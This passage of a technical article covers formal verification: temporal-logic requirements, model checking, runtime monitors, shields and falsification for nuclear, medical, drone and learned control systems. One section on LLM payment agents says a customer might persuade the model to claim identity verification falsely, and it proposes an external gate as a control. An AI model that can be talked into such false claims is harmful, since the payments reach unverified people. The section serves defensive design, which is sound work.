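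One of the faults shows why. A controller memorises the current measurement as its target when an operator switches it on. After a restart, the four sensors have no valid readings yet, so the logic passes on a default value of zero. If the operator switches the controller on in the same processing cycle in which the readings become valid, it memorises the old zero, compares the true measurement with it, and issues an unnecessary "close" command. The fault involved five of the model's 73 blocks. To find it, a tester would have had to restart the system and switch the controller on in exactly that cycle.

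The analyst found this fault with a formula about the target value. A more direct way to look for spurious actuation is to turn a requirement round. If a request must eventually lead to a response, the two formulas are

G ( request → F response )

G ( response → O request )

where O means "now or at some earlier time". The second formula forbids a response that no request has ever preceded. It has a gap, since one genuine request early in the run permits any number of unprompted responses later. Pakonen and colleagues close the gap with a stricter formula that requires a new request after each completed response.

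These models assumed that the hardware works. To check that a system with four redundant divisions survives a failure, the team let the signals of one division take arbitrary values. The divisions are identical, so it doesn't matter which one fails. The engineer also needs to model the final voting logic in only one healthy division. In the experiments, this method added at most 16.3 seconds to the checking time. Earlier attempts, which modelled failures of every processor and connection, had taken too long.

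### Why the properties were the hard part

VTT's analysts found it easier to build the models than to write the formulas. In *User-friendly formal specification languages*, Pakonen, Pang and colleagues (2016) examined 1,079 formulas that two analysts with about eight years' experience each had written for four nuclear clients. About 60% had the form G ( p → q ), and eleven LTL templates covered 81%. Nearly a quarter of the formulas referred to a specific earlier or later step, and the standard catalogue of patterns handles such timing poorly.

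Pakonen and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the logic and the training it requires. Their figures suggest that this is only part of the cause, because G ( p → q ) is about as simple as a temporal formula can be. The analyst also has to work out which *p* and *q* matter, and the documents often leave this out. For example, they rarely state that a valve must not close without a reason.

Setting these figures beside the 66 faults shows which formulas paid off.

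| Type of formula | Share of the 1,079 formulas | Share of the 66 faults |
|---|---|---|
| G ( p → q ) | 60% | 20% |
| G ( ( p ∧ X q ) → X r ) | 6% | 15% |
| A given sequence of steps never occurs | 2% | 12% |
| G ( p → O q ) | 2% | 8% |

The three types that refer to other steps made up about a tenth of the formulas and accounted for about a third of the faults found. The comparison is rough because the formulas date from 2014 to 2016 and the faults from 2008 to 2020. Analysts may also write these types of formula mostly where they already suspect faults.

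Even a formula that finds a fault can miss part of its requirement. *Examples of I&C design issues found with model checking* includes the requirement that a signal ACT be set if a variable drops below 10. The formula is

G ( ( VAR > 10 ∧ X ( VAR < 10 ) ) → X ACT )

The formula failed, which exposed a real fault. But the requirement could have been false even if the formula had passed. The formula does not apply when the variable goes from 11 to 10 and then to 9, because the variable never moves directly from above 10 to below 10. Writing VAR ≥ 10 in the first condition would fix this.

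### An infusion pump's buttons and displays

Kim and colleagues' work on the FDA's pump requirements covered the software that controls the motor. A nurse can also cause an overdose by misreading a display or entering the wrong rate, so *Verification of User Interface Software* (Harrison, Masci and colleagues, 2016) checked a commercial infusion pump against draft FDA requirements on how people use such devices.

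They formalised each requirement in two stages. Suppose the rule is that nobody can clear the pump's settings without confirming. The general version, which applies to any pump, could be

G ( ( set ∧ X ¬set ) → confirm )

where *set* means that the pump holds settings and *confirm* that the user's current action is a confirmation. The engineer then has to define *confirm* for the particular device. This pump has three function keys whose meaning changes with the mode, and a label on the screen shows what each one currently does. *Confirm* might then mean "the user presses the first key while its label reads 'yes'". At both stages the team may need to consult specialists in human error and the regulator, because a poor definition can make the requirement pass for the wrong reason.

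The manufacturer's code was not available, so the researchers built the model by hand from user manuals, simulations and the pump itself. Like Kim and colleagues, they checked the model with false claims, such as "the pump never starts infusing", and could compare the key presses in each counterexample with logs from the real device. They also built an on-screen prototype driven by the model so that people who don't read formulas could try it.

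All the formalised requirements held. The team proved them with both NuSMV and PVS, a theorem prover, except for those that involve entering complete numbers, which they proved with PVS alone. The extended model for these was too large for NuSMV, since two settings with a thousand possible values each already give a million combinations. PVS can reason about all the values at once, but often needs guidance from a person.

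This is good evidence that engineers can apply such requirements to a real product, but weaker evidence that the pump is safe. When a requirement fails, the method allows the team to redesign the device, revise the formula or rely on another safeguard. Researchers studying a finished product can't redesign it, so they can only revise the formula or rely on another safeguard. They could also miss a difference between the model and the code if it never appeared in the manuals or during their trials.

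### From aviation documents to monitors in flight

A drone meets too many situations to model completely, especially if it uses machine learning to recognise objects. *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schirmer, 2025), a doctoral thesis written at the German Aerospace Center, instead turns requirements into monitors that check each flight as it happens. The thesis draws partly on ASTM F3269-21, an industry standard for aircraft with functions that are hard to certify. Under this standard, a monitor watches such a function and, if the behaviour becomes unsafe, switches to a simpler recovery function, which can be as drastic as releasing a parachute.

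Aviation standards divide requirements into those for single components, systems and the whole aircraft. Schirmer adds levels for the mission and the operation, and gives example rules for each.

| Level | Example rule |
|---|---|
| Component | The laser range sensor delivers a valid measurement at least once a second |
| System | Changes in speed match the measured acceleration |
| Aircraft | After a command to climb, the altimeter shows a climb within one second |
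| Mission | The drone reaches point A, then B, then G |
| Operation | If an emergency helicopter enters the airspace, the drone triggers a safe landing within 30 seconds |

The mission rule becomes

( ¬atB U atA ) ∧ ( ¬atG U atB ) ∧ F atG

A monitor can report a violation as soon as the drone reaches B before A. But F atG, which requires the drone to eventually reach G, is a liveness property, so the monitor can report its violation only when a deadline passes or the mission ends.

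An expert needs to check some of the numbers before anyone uses them. Schirmer gives the climb rule a one-second limit in one place and a three-second limit in another, and a slow aircraft could meet the three-second limit but not the one-second limit. The landing rule limits only how long the drone may take to trigger the landing. A drone that descends at 3 metres per second from 120 metres needs another 40 seconds to reach the ground. If the helicopter needs clear airspace sooner than that, the expert has to add a time limit on the landing itself.

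For many European drone flights, operators must submit a risk assessment and a document describing where and how the drone will fly. The permitted airspace becomes a geofence, a virtual boundary that a monitor compares with the drone's position. Schirmer's version also estimates how soon the drone could cross the boundary, which leaves time to act. The monitors worked aboard real aircraft in flight tests, but a few successful flights cannot show how often they would fail.

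A monitor enforces its specification, including any mistakes in it. Schirmer developed a tool that proves properties of the specification before the flight. The tool found previously unknown critical errors in existing avionics specifications.

### Business rules for software agents

A language model can act as a software agent, choosing calls to other programs in order to look up an account, change a booking or send money. A company might require the agent to identify the user before any payment. As a formula, this is the precedence pattern:

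¬pay W identified

The formula is too weak for a bank. Once the agent has identified one customer, it may pay from anyone's account for ever after. A better rule has separate propositions for each account *a*:

G ( payₐ → ( ¬logoutₐ S identifiedₐ ) )

S means "since". Whenever the agent makes a payment from account *a*, the account's owner must have identified themselves and not logged out since.

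The propositions matter as much as the operators. If *identified* becomes true when the language model writes that it has verified the customer, a customer may be able to persuade the model to write this without being verified. Setting *identified* from the login service's reply is safer. An agent may also have several ways to move money, such as refunds and gift vouchers, and *pay* has to include them all.

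A language model is far too large for a model checker to explore, so the engineer can put a gate between the agent and the payment service, and model the agent as a component that may request anything at any time. If the checker proves the rule for the gate, and no payment can bypass it, the rule holds whatever the language model produces. The gate is a shield in the usual sense if it also replaces a forbidden request with a permitted action, such as asking the customer to log in.

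A supplier's claim that its agent never pays an unidentified user could rest on such a gate, on test conversations or on an instruction to the language model. Tests alone cannot establish that this never happens, because even if 1,000 representative conversations contain no violation, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000. With a proved gate, it is more useful to measure how many legitimate payments still go through and how often the login service accepts the wrong person.

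### Are the limits stable, measurable and agreed?

| Field | Stable? | Measurable? | Agreed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative robots | Until someone changes the robot's speed, tool or layout | Distance is, within sensor error; intentions are not | A standard defines the modes, but each site matches them to its hazards |
| Nuclear control logic | Usually for years, since changes need approval | Signals inside the logic are exact | Mostly, though some requirements remain unwritten |
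| Infusion-pump interfaces | General rules last longer than any one device | Key presses are; a nurse's attention is not | The regulator's drafts leave room for interpretation |
| Drones | The geofence changes with each operation | Position is, within navigation error | The permitted airspace is; reaction times vary |
| Software agents | A company can change its rules at any time | Calls to other programs are; a person's identity only indirectly | Often only within one company |

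Each weakness needs a different remedy. When a limit changes, engineers can repeat the check, which may take only seconds once the model exists. When no sensor can measure a quantity, they need a stand-in and have to find out how well it tracks that quantity. Disagreement between experts is harder to resolve with software, because the checker can prove either side's formula without showing which side is right. Medical limits often have all three problems, since a safe blood pressure can differ between patients and change during an illness, and the specialists treating it can disagree about what it is.

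## Checking learned treatment policies against temporal properties

Sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill, often causes dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors treat this with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, and adjust both doses as they go. Researchers have trained software to choose these doses by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulated environment and learns to favour those that earn more reward. The resulting policy is usually a large neural network, so nobody can read its dosing rules as they could read a pump's control logic. A model checker can still check the policy if the trained network always outputs the same dose for the same measurements.

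### From a policy to a Markov chain

Suppose an MDP has three states: *ill*, *survived* and *died*. At each step the policy gives an ill patient either a gentle or an aggressive treatment, with these made-up probabilities:

| Treatment | Stays ill | Survives | Dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Aggressive | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The patient's chance of survival has no single value until the policy fixes the choice of treatment. If the policy always chooses the gentle treatment, only the probabilities in the top row apply. Together with the states, they form a Markov chain, a model in which chance alone determines what happens next. Computer scientists call this the policy's *induced* Markov chain.

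PCTL formulas have exact probabilities on such a chain. Let *p* be the probability of F survived for an ill patient on the gentle treatment. The patient survives at the next step with probability 0.3, or stays ill with probability 0.6 and faces the same odds again, so

p = 0.3 + 0.6p, which gives p = 0.75

For the aggressive treatment, p = 0.5 + 0.2p, which gives 0.625. Over two steps, however, the aggressive treatment does better, with a survival probability of 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.60, compared with 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.48 for the gentle one. The gentle policy therefore satisfies P≥0.7 [ F survived ] but not P≥0.55 [ F≤2 survived ], while the aggressive policy satisfies only the second. A checker can also find the highest and lowest probabilities over all policies, including those that switch between treatments. For eventual survival, these are 0.75 and 0.625.

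A larger chain has one such equation for each state, and the checker solves them together. It only has to run the network once in each state and record the action, without analysing the network's internal calculations. COOL-MC, a tool built around the model checker Storm, begins at the starting state, adds every state that could follow the network's action, and repeats this for each new state. It requires a finite list of actions and a policy that depends only on the current state.

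### What no sepsis policy can avoid

Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, applied the tool to ICU-Sepsis, a public benchmark based on about 17,000 patient records from an intensive-care database. The benchmark follows the approach of the AI Clinician, an earlier system that learned sepsis doses from the same database. ICU-Sepsis groups similar patient conditions into clusters and describes each cluster by its average on 47 measurements, such as age, blood pressure and the previous fluid dose. The MDP has 717 states, including an added starting state, and 25 actions, which combine five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. The reward is 1 if the patient is alive at 90 days and 0 otherwise.

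Before training a network, Gross calculated what any policy could achieve in this model. The formulas use three labels. *HighSOFA* marks states in the top quarter for SOFA, a score for organ failure. *HighLactate* marks states in the top quarter for lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen. *lowPressure* marks states in the bottom quarter for mean blood pressure.

| Formula | Lowest probability under any policy | Highest |
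|---|---|---|
| F survived | 0.633 | 0.8751 |
| ¬highSOFA U survived | 0.2986 | 0.4667 |
| ¬highSOFA U died | 0.0504 | not given |
| F highSOFA | 0.4428 | not given |
| F lowPressure | 0.5274 | not given |
| F ( highSOFA ∧ lowPressure ) | 0.1865 | not given |
| F ( highSOFA ∧ highLactate ) | 0.2047 | 0.4145 |

An expert might want "never low pressure", or G ¬lowPressure, as a hard limit. No policy can guarantee this, because at least 52.74% of patients reach a low-pressure state under every policy, so the formula holds for at most 47.26%. Some patients violate it before the policy acts, because the model takes its starting states from real admissions, and some people are admitted with low pressure.

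By contrast, a policy can always satisfy G ( lowPressure → vasopressor ), which requires some vasopressor whenever blood pressure is low, because every action is available in every clinical state. Doctors would have to decide whether this rule is good medicine, since some patients with low blood pressure may need only fluids. Gross suggests checking how often a policy withholds vasopressors when pressure is low, but does not report a result.

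The figures in the table can come from different policies, so a designer may not be able to achieve several at once. Suppose a policy minimises the share of patients who ever reach a high SOFA score, at 44.28%, so that 55.72% never reach one. At most 46.67% of all patients can survive without a high score. If every patient in the model eventually survives or dies, at least 9.05% must therefore die without one, whereas another policy keeps such deaths down to 5.04%. A designer who minimised only organ failure would get a policy whose figures look better partly because some patients die before their score gets high.

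### Good results for poor reasons

Gross first used Storm to calculate a policy with the highest possible survival probability. Gross then trained the network to copy that policy's choices, and finally trained it on 25,000 simulated patients while a shield replaced any action that was not optimal. The trained policy reached the maximum survival probability, 0.8751. This mostly confirms that the copying worked, because the network was trained on the optimal choices. Gross still trained a network because Storm's policy is only a list of states and actions, whereas a network takes measurements as input and might work for patients who don't match any cluster.

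In the induced chain, about 21.6% of patients survive without any treatment from the policy. At some point, 54.1% receive the maximum fluid level with no vasopressor, and 10.3% receive the maximum level of both.

To find out which measurements mattered, Gross disconnected them from the network one at a time, rebuilt the chain and recalculated survival. Survival fell most when Gross disconnected the fluid dose from the previous four hours. In another test, Gross shuffled the values of one measurement between states and checked whether the network's choice of action changed. The previous fluid dose was the most important input in 93.4% of states.

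Gross suspects that the network learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. In the model, sicker patients tend to have received more fluid, so the last dose is a rough guide to their condition. In a hospital, the recorded dose can be misleading. If an ambulance crew gave a patient two litres of fluid and nobody recorded it, the network would receive a previous dose of zero. The policy could satisfy every formula in the study and still choose badly for this patient, because the formulas describe states and actions but not the reasons for an action.

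The 93.4% doesn't measure how much the other inputs contributed. An input can rank first by a small margin, and the previous dose may partly help the network recognise which cluster a patient is in. Gross also reports a probability of 1 that a patient reaches a state where the dose ranks first. This adds little, because a patient who passes through several states will almost certainly reach one of the 93.4%. The formula G doseFirst, which requires the dose to rank first in every state the patient passes through, would be more informative.

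### Exact answers about an approximate model

No clinician set the thresholds for the labels. The label *lowPressure* covers about a quarter of the states by design, whether or not the pressure in them is dangerous. A clinician would be more likely to give a limit in millimetres of mercury, and a different limit would change the floor of 0.5274.

The survival probabilities are exact for the model, but the model's own probabilities are estimates. With 716 states and 25 actions, there are 17,900 state-action combinations, about as many as there were patients. Each patient usually contributes several steps, but doctors rarely choose some doses for some conditions, so the estimates for those combinations are probably based on few cases. The maximum survival probability of 0.8751 is probably too high, because a search for the best policy favours actions whose results the model overestimates.

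The records date from 2001 to 2012, and sepsis care has changed since. Clustering also removes differences between patients that might affect their treatment. The benchmark's developers warn against using it to guide medical practice, and Gross repeats the warning. The study is good evidence that a checker can find unreachable limits and suspicious behavior in a learned policy, but it doesn't establish how any dose affects real patients.

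### Ordering platelets

The sepsis network reached all 717 states, so its chain has as many states as the full MDP. In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained a network to order platelets, which help stop bleeding, for a Dutch regional blood bank. Platelets last about five days, so a large order may go to waste and a small one may leave patients without any. The full MDP for this problem has 1,684,220 states, but the trained policy's chain for the stockout check has only 5,209.

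One example requirement was

P≤0.05 [ F≤200 empty ]

which limits the chance of running out within 200 steps to 5%. The trained policy satisfies it with a probability of 2.9%. The model uses two steps per day, so this covers 100 days. If the risk stayed constant, the chance of running out within a year would be about 10%.

A policy can satisfy such a limit and still be far from the best available. Storm calculated that stock would run out with a probability of about 3 in 10 billion under the optimal policy. That figure is too low, because the model caps demand at 20 units a day, so a stock of 21 can never run out in one day. The network was also trained to reduce shortage and waste together, not just the chance of running out.

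Gross also calculated the probability of running out when stock had never previously fallen below five units:

stock ≥ 5 U≤200 empty

The result was 1.5%, and Gross concludes that about half of all stockouts come without warning while the rest follow a gradual decline. But if stock dips to four units in the first week, recovers, and drops to zero in a single day two months later, the formula does not count that stockout as sudden, so the true share of sudden stockouts is at least half. The formula F ( stock ≥ 5 ∧ X empty ), with the same time limit, would count every sudden stockout.

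The chain also lets an engineer test a change without retraining the network. When Gross replaced every order of 14 units with an order of 6, the chance of an empty store and the chance of a full one hardly changed.

### How a shield works

Checking a finished policy can reveal a fault but doesn't prevent it, whereas a shield replaces unsafe actions as they arise. To build one for a safety property, an engineer needs a model of how each action can change the state. The procedure has three steps:

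1. Find the safe set, the states from which some choice of actions can always keep the rule, by working backwards as in a realizability check. A car five metres from a wall at motorway speed has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time, so that state is outside the set.
2. For each state in the set, list the actions that cannot lead outside it.
3. During use, compare the policy's proposed action with the list. If the action is on the list, let it through. If not, replace it with one that is.

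The shield treats the policy as a black box, so the same shield works for any network, however badly trained. The shield's guarantee depends on the model used in the first two steps. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) calls a shield minimally intervening if it replaces an action only when that action could take the system outside the safe set. Choosing the best replacement remains an open problem even for a minimally intervening shield.

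The shield in the sepsis study instead permitted only the actions that Storm had found optimal for survival, and replaced any other action with one of these at random. "Unsafe" therefore meant "not optimal in the model", and the shield contained no expert limit, such as a maximum vasopressor dose. If the model overestimates the benefit of a dose, such a shield enforces the mistake. To test an expert's limit, an engineer could delete the forbidden actions from the MDP and recalculate the maximum. Any drop below 0.8751 would be the model's estimate of how much the limit reduces survival.

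### Shields for rules that change

A shield normally enforces one fixed set of rules, but new rules can appear during use, as when a robot discovers an obstacle. Corsi and colleagues divided the robot's surroundings into a grid, prepared a shield for each cell that might be blocked, and combined the relevant shields as the robot moved. Preparing a separate shield for every possible arrangement of obstacles would have required 2⁴⁰⁰ shields even for the coarsest grid, which had 400 cells.

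The combined shield permits only the actions that every individual shield permits, and there may be none. If one shield allows only a left turn in some state and another allows only a right turn, the software has to remove that state, along with any state from which reaching it is unavoidable. The same could happen in medicine if a kidney problem ruled out one drug and an allergy ruled out the only alternative.

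Preparation took 3 to 19 minutes, depending on the grid. Each update during use took a fraction of a second to a few seconds on average, up to five times faster than computing a new shield. This is still slow for a robot whose model advances in steps of 0.1 seconds. The robot could keep using the old shield during an update, because each shield treats everything beyond the sensor's range as an obstacle. The proof that the robot never collides assumes that obstacles don't move.

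In some simulations the robot got stuck, which a safety shield permits. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) proposes shields that also enforce liveness properties, which require that a goal is eventually reached but set no deadline. These shields apply to policies that choose actions at random with certain probabilities, and they raise the probability of actions that lead towards the goal. A user can change the size of this increase during operation, for instance when a robot's battery runs low.

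Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, enforce deadlines written in STL while a simulated robot is still learning. In one task, the robot had to reach either of two moving chargers in every window of 90 time steps:

G[0,210] F[0,90] ( charger1 ∨ charger2 )

At each step, the software makes the smallest correction to the network's action that keeps the most urgent deadline within reach. The robot satisfied this formula in 99.56% of training episodes. In a harder task, with two additional moving targets and a charger, it succeeded in 95.2% of episodes.

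Yüksel and colleagues describe the formula as a hard constraint, but it is a soft constraint with a large penalty, because their calculation lets the robot miss a deadline when it can't move fast enough. They prove a bound on the delay, but it depends on how much slack the calculation uses, so it doesn't give a user a maximum delay in advance. A late recharge may be acceptable for a robot, but a pump that gave a dose slightly before the end of the lockout would break the physician's limit.

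### Repairing rules when an assumption fails

Shields also depend on environment assumptions. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, study what to do when one fails. Their main example is a pump that keeps water out of a mine. It must run after high water, but must not run after methane appears, because it could cause an explosion:

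G ( highwater → X pump )

G ( methane → X ¬pump )

The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the rules contradict each other and the shield has no permitted action. The researchers' software then pauses the system and repairs the specification:

1. It weakens the failed assumption until it allows what has just happened. Here it can simply delete the assumption.
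2. It checks whether the rules are still realizable. They are not, because methane and high water can now coincide.
3. It weakens a rule until some controller can satisfy the whole set. The pumping rule becomes G ( ( highwater ∧ ¬methane ) → X pump ).
4. It computes a new shield from the repaired specification.

Georgescu and colleagues trained networks in a simulated mine where the assumption held, then tested them in conditions where it could fail. Their comparison included two learning methods that penalise violations instead of blocking them. The rewards are negative because pumping and high water incur penalties.

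| Controller | Test runs that satisfied the repaired rules | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Network without a shield | 0% | −672 |
| Network with a fixed shield for both original rules | 0% | −747 |
| Network with a shield that repairs its rules | 100% | −765 |
| Fixed controller built from the repaired rules, no learning | 100% | −1,018 |
| Two learning methods with penalties | 1% each | −780 and −691 |

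When the original rules conflicted, the fixed shield allowed the network's choice, which could mean running the pump while methane was present. One violation was enough to fail a run. The scores were based only on the repaired rules, so leaving the pump off when there was both high water and methane counted as a success, even though it broke the original pumping rule.

The second test used Seaquest, a video game in which a submarine rescues divers before its oxygen runs out. The specification assumed that oxygen fell by one unit per step, but in the test it began to fall twice as fast. The repair kept the rule that oxygen must never reach zero and dropped the duty to rescue divers at two of the depths. The repaired shield kept oxygen above zero in every run, while the original shield always failed to do so. The two penalty methods also succeeded every time, but with much lower rewards, because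 they had learned very cautious policies.

A shield built in advance from the repaired rules did as well on oxygen as one that repaired itself. Automatic repair is therefore useful because nobody has to foresee the failure. An expert who had considered high water and methane together could have written the better rule from the start. Repair also begins only after an assumption has failed, and pausing a controller may be more dangerous when it is treating a patient than when it is playing a video game.

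To guarantee that high water eventually clears, Georgescu and colleagues had to assume that the mine is repeatedly free of methane for two steps in a row. No finite record can refute this assumption, so its failure never triggers a repair. The software can only warn that such a methane-free period has not occurred for a long time.

Logic alone also can't determine which rule to weaken. Weakening either of the mine's rules would have removed the contradiction. Georgescu and colleagues weakened the pumping rule because they judged an explosion to be the greater danger. Similarly, a doctor would have to choose which of the insulin pump's two conflicting hard limits to weaken before software could safely repair the rules.

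## Simulation tests of automated insulin delivery

In an artificial pancreas, software adjusts an insulin pump every few minutes, using readings from a glucose sensor. An expert's limits for it mostly concern the patient's glucose, so testing them requires a model of the patient's body as well as the software. The widely used Dalla Man model tracks ten quantities, such as the insulin in the blood plasma, and has an equation for how fast each changes. These quantities vary continuously, so a model checker can't list the states one by one as it could for a pump's buttons.

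Silvetti, Nenzi and colleagues (2018) note in *Signal Convolution Logic* that exhaustive verification is in general undecidable for systems that combine continuous change with switching software. Reachability analysis instead calculates a region that is certain to contain every possible behaviour, but this region is usually wider than the true range. If glucose never really falls below 80 mg/dL but the calculated region extends down to 60, the analysis can't confirm that glucose stays at or above 70 mg/dL.

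The method can still work for a simple controller. *Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model* (Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan, 2017) analyses one that switches between five preset insulin rates. The virtual patient starts with glucose between 120 and 160 mg/dL, eats 50 to 90 grams of carbohydrate, and then fasts for 12 hours, while the sensor may be wrong by up to 10 mg/dL. The limits included a glucose floor of 70 mg/dL and a ceiling of 300 mg/dL. Each run of the analysis took less than half an hour. To make this possible, Chen and colleagues used one published set of patient parameters and replaced the equations for digestion with a simpler curve. They did not prove how far the curve can differ from the equations, so a proof covers one simplified virtual patient.

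Simulation needs fewer simplifications and can run the real control software, but nobody can simulate every case. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 144 decisions in 12 hours. Even if each reading could only be exact, 10 too high or 10 too low, there would be 3¹⁴⁴ (about 5 × 10⁶⁸) possible sequences. Engineers therefore search for the runs most likely to break a limit.

### The simulated loop

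The simulation repeats four steps:

1. The simulated sensor takes the patient's glucose and adds an error.
2. The controller reads the result and chooses an insulin rate.
3. The simulated pump delivers insulin at that rate until the next reading.
4. The patient model calculates the new glucose level from the insulin, any meals and the body's own processes.

Insulin delivered under the skin starts to act after about 20 minutes, peaks at around 90 minutes and lasts for four to six hours. The pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered, so a dose at midnight may cause dangerously low blood glucose at 3 a.m. The controller therefore has to act on a forecast of blood glucose, and a test has to cover many hours.

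### Falsification step by step

Falsification is a search for a simulation that breaks a formula. It uses the robustness value, which is negative for a violation:

1. Set a permitted range for everything that may vary, such as meals, sensor errors and the patient's parameters.
2. Choose a value for each and simulate the loop.
3. Compute the robustness value of the trace.
4. If the value is negative, stop and report the violation.
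5. Otherwise, adjust the choices to try to lower the value, and go back to step 2. Give up after a fixed number of simulations.

The goal of the search is to find the list of choices *w* that gives the lowest robustness value, ρ(w). A sensor error that changes over time must be represented as a finite list of numbers, such as one error for each hour.

In a hypothetical search for a violation of G(g ≥ 70), the patient always takes enough insulin for a 60-gram dinner but may eat more or less than that.

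| Simulation | Dinner (grams) | Sensor error | Lowest glucose | Robustness | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0 | 96 | +26 | Try a sensor that reads high |
| 2 | 60 | +8 | 85 | +15 | Keep the error, try a larger dinner |
| 3 | 80 | +8 | 91 | +21 | Go back, try a smaller dinner |
| 4 | 45 | +8 | 74 | +4 | Increase the error |
| 5 | 45 | +10 | 68 | −2 | Stop and report the violation |

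A search that only moves to lower values can get stuck where every small change raises the value, even if a violation exists elsewhere. Simulated annealing avoids this by accepting higher values, often at first and rarely later. Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018), in *Local Descent for Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems (Extended Technical Report)*, combine simulated annealing with a more direct method. They find the moment when a trace comes closest to violating the formula, then use the system's equations to calculate which small change in the inputs would bring the trace closer to a violation.

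### A controller from clinical trials

Sankaranarayanan, Kumar and colleagues, in *Model-Based Falsification of an Artificial Pancreas Control System*, tested an overnight controller that was in clinical trials at the time. They put its actual software, about 900 lines of code, into a loop with the Dalla Man model. The software uses a Kalman filter, a method of estimating a changing quantity from noisy readings, to predict glucose 30 minutes ahead. In simplified form, its rules are:

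| Action | Condition |
|---|---|
| Turn the pump off | The prediction is at most 80, and the pump has been off for less than 180 minutes in total and less than 120 of the last 150 |
| Give extra insulin | The prediction is at least 150, the pump is on, and it has been off for less than 180 minutes in total |
| Return to the normal rate | The pump is off, and either the prediction is at least 70 or the pump has reached one of its two limits on time off |

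If the pump is off and the prediction is 75, the first and third rules both apply. The paper leaves out many details of the code, which presumably resolve this overlap. The limits on time off also mean that insulin resumes after three hours even if glucose is still below 70. This may be deliberate, because going without insulin for too long is also dangerous.

The team wrote ten properties about low glucose, high glucose and how the controller compares with no automatic control. They give examples of the questions that such properties answer, which translate into formulas like these, with times in minutes:

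| Question | Limit |
|---|---|
| Is the pump always off when the sensor reads below 70? | G ( reading < 70 → off ) |
| Can the controller give extra insulin when glucose is low? | G ( g < 70 → ¬extra ) |
| Can low glucose last more than three hours? | G F[0,180] ( g ≥ 70 ) |
| Can high glucose last more than five hours? | G F[0,300] ( g ≤ 180 ) |

The falsification tool S-TaLiRo found violations of eight of the ten properties. The project's poster, *In Silico Functional Verification of Artificial Pancreas Control Algorithms*, shows insulin delivery resuming while glucose was low and the pump stopping while glucose was high. It reports "exhaustive" simulation of millions of meal and insulin patterns, which is a thorough search but covers only a tiny fraction of the possible patterns.

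According to Chen and colleagues, the cause was certain patterns of sensor error that made the Kalman filter's forecast wrong. The search found no case in which the controller gave extra insulin while glucose was low. Even without a violation, the robustness value measures how close the controller came to one. If *extra* counts as plus or minus infinity, the value for G ( g < 70 → ¬extra ) is the lowest glucose at which the controller gave extra insulin, minus 70. A best result of +12 would mean that the lowest glucose at which the search found extra insulin was 82, though a longer search might find it at 75.

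In a 45-patient trial of an earlier version, people spent more time in the target range with the controller. This is compatible with the eight violations, because the trial measured results on ordinary nights, while the violations came from a search for the worst night that could be constructed. Real sensor errors might never follow the patterns found in that search. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues therefore suggest giving each violation a likelihood score, so designers can decide which ones justify a change. They also suggest changes to the software.

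### SENTIL and the whole parameter space

Some tools estimate how often a formula fails instead of looking for the worst case. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *SENTIL*, tested their tool on an insulin controller in the UVA/Padova simulator, a set of virtual patients based on the Dalla Man model. The FDA accepts this simulator in place of animal tests, which is not the same as approving the controllers people test in it. Their requirement for a 24-hour day was

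P≥0.999 [ G ( 70 ≤ g ≤ 180 ) ] ∧ P<0.001 [ F ( g < 60 ) ]

The second half adds almost nothing, since glucose that stays above 70 all day never falls below 60.

Quansah and Bonnah varied seven parameters: insulin sensitivity, carbohydrate absorption, the body's own glucose production, glucose use, stomach emptying, body weight and the size of random sensor errors. They chose 1,000 combinations by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each parameter's range into 1,000 equal slices and uses every slice once. For each combination, they simulated a day with three meals. The simulations took 4.3 minutes in total.

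The controller failed for virtual patients with high insulin sensitivity (a glucose drop of more than 180 mg/dL per unit) and fast carbohydrate absorption. In these patients, glucose rose above 180 mg/dL after meals with a probability of 0.043. The researchers cut the amount of insulin the controller gives for each mg/dL of glucose (its gain) from 0.05 to 0.038 units. They report that this restored safety "across the entire parameter space".

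The repair is puzzling because it lowers the gain, yet the reported violations were for high glucose, which less insulin would normally make worse. If the gain applies to the distance from a target, the old setting gives 0.5 units of insulin for a reading 10 mg/dL too high. In a patient whose glucose falls by 180 mg/dL per unit, that dose would eventually lower glucose by 90 mg/dL, so the obvious danger is low glucose. A lower gain could help if the old one caused swings in both directions. An expert would want to see the glucose traces before accepting the new value.

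The claim about the entire parameter space is statistical, and 1,000 simulations are too few to support even the 99.9% in the formula. Even if none of 1,000 independent runs with the new gain broke the limits, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, as with the software agent's test conversations. That is three times what the formula allows. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. The paper also gives a general rule for the number of runs *N* needed to estimate a probability to within ε, with a chance δ of being wrong:

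N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 1.8 million runs. The rule is conservative, but 1,000 runs are still far too few for a precise estimate. Both calculations are only a rough guide here because they assume independent samples, and Latin hypercube samples are not independent.

More runs would not turn the result into a proof. Suppose the controller always fails when all seven parameters are in the top fifth of their ranges, and never fails otherwise. That region is 1/5⁷, or 1/78,125, of the space, so 1,000 samples would almost certainly miss it, and the controller would meet the 99.9% requirement. But a patient whose parameters fell in that region would be in danger every day. The percentage also describes combinations spread evenly over the ranges, whereas real patients may cluster in some parts.

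The ranges matter as much as the number of samples. The standard deviation of the sensor error was at most 2 mg/dL, so errors above 6 mg/dL would be rare if they followed a normal distribution. Chen and colleagues allowed errors of up to 10 mg/dL at every reading, and the controller from the clinical trials failed when the errors formed misleading patterns.

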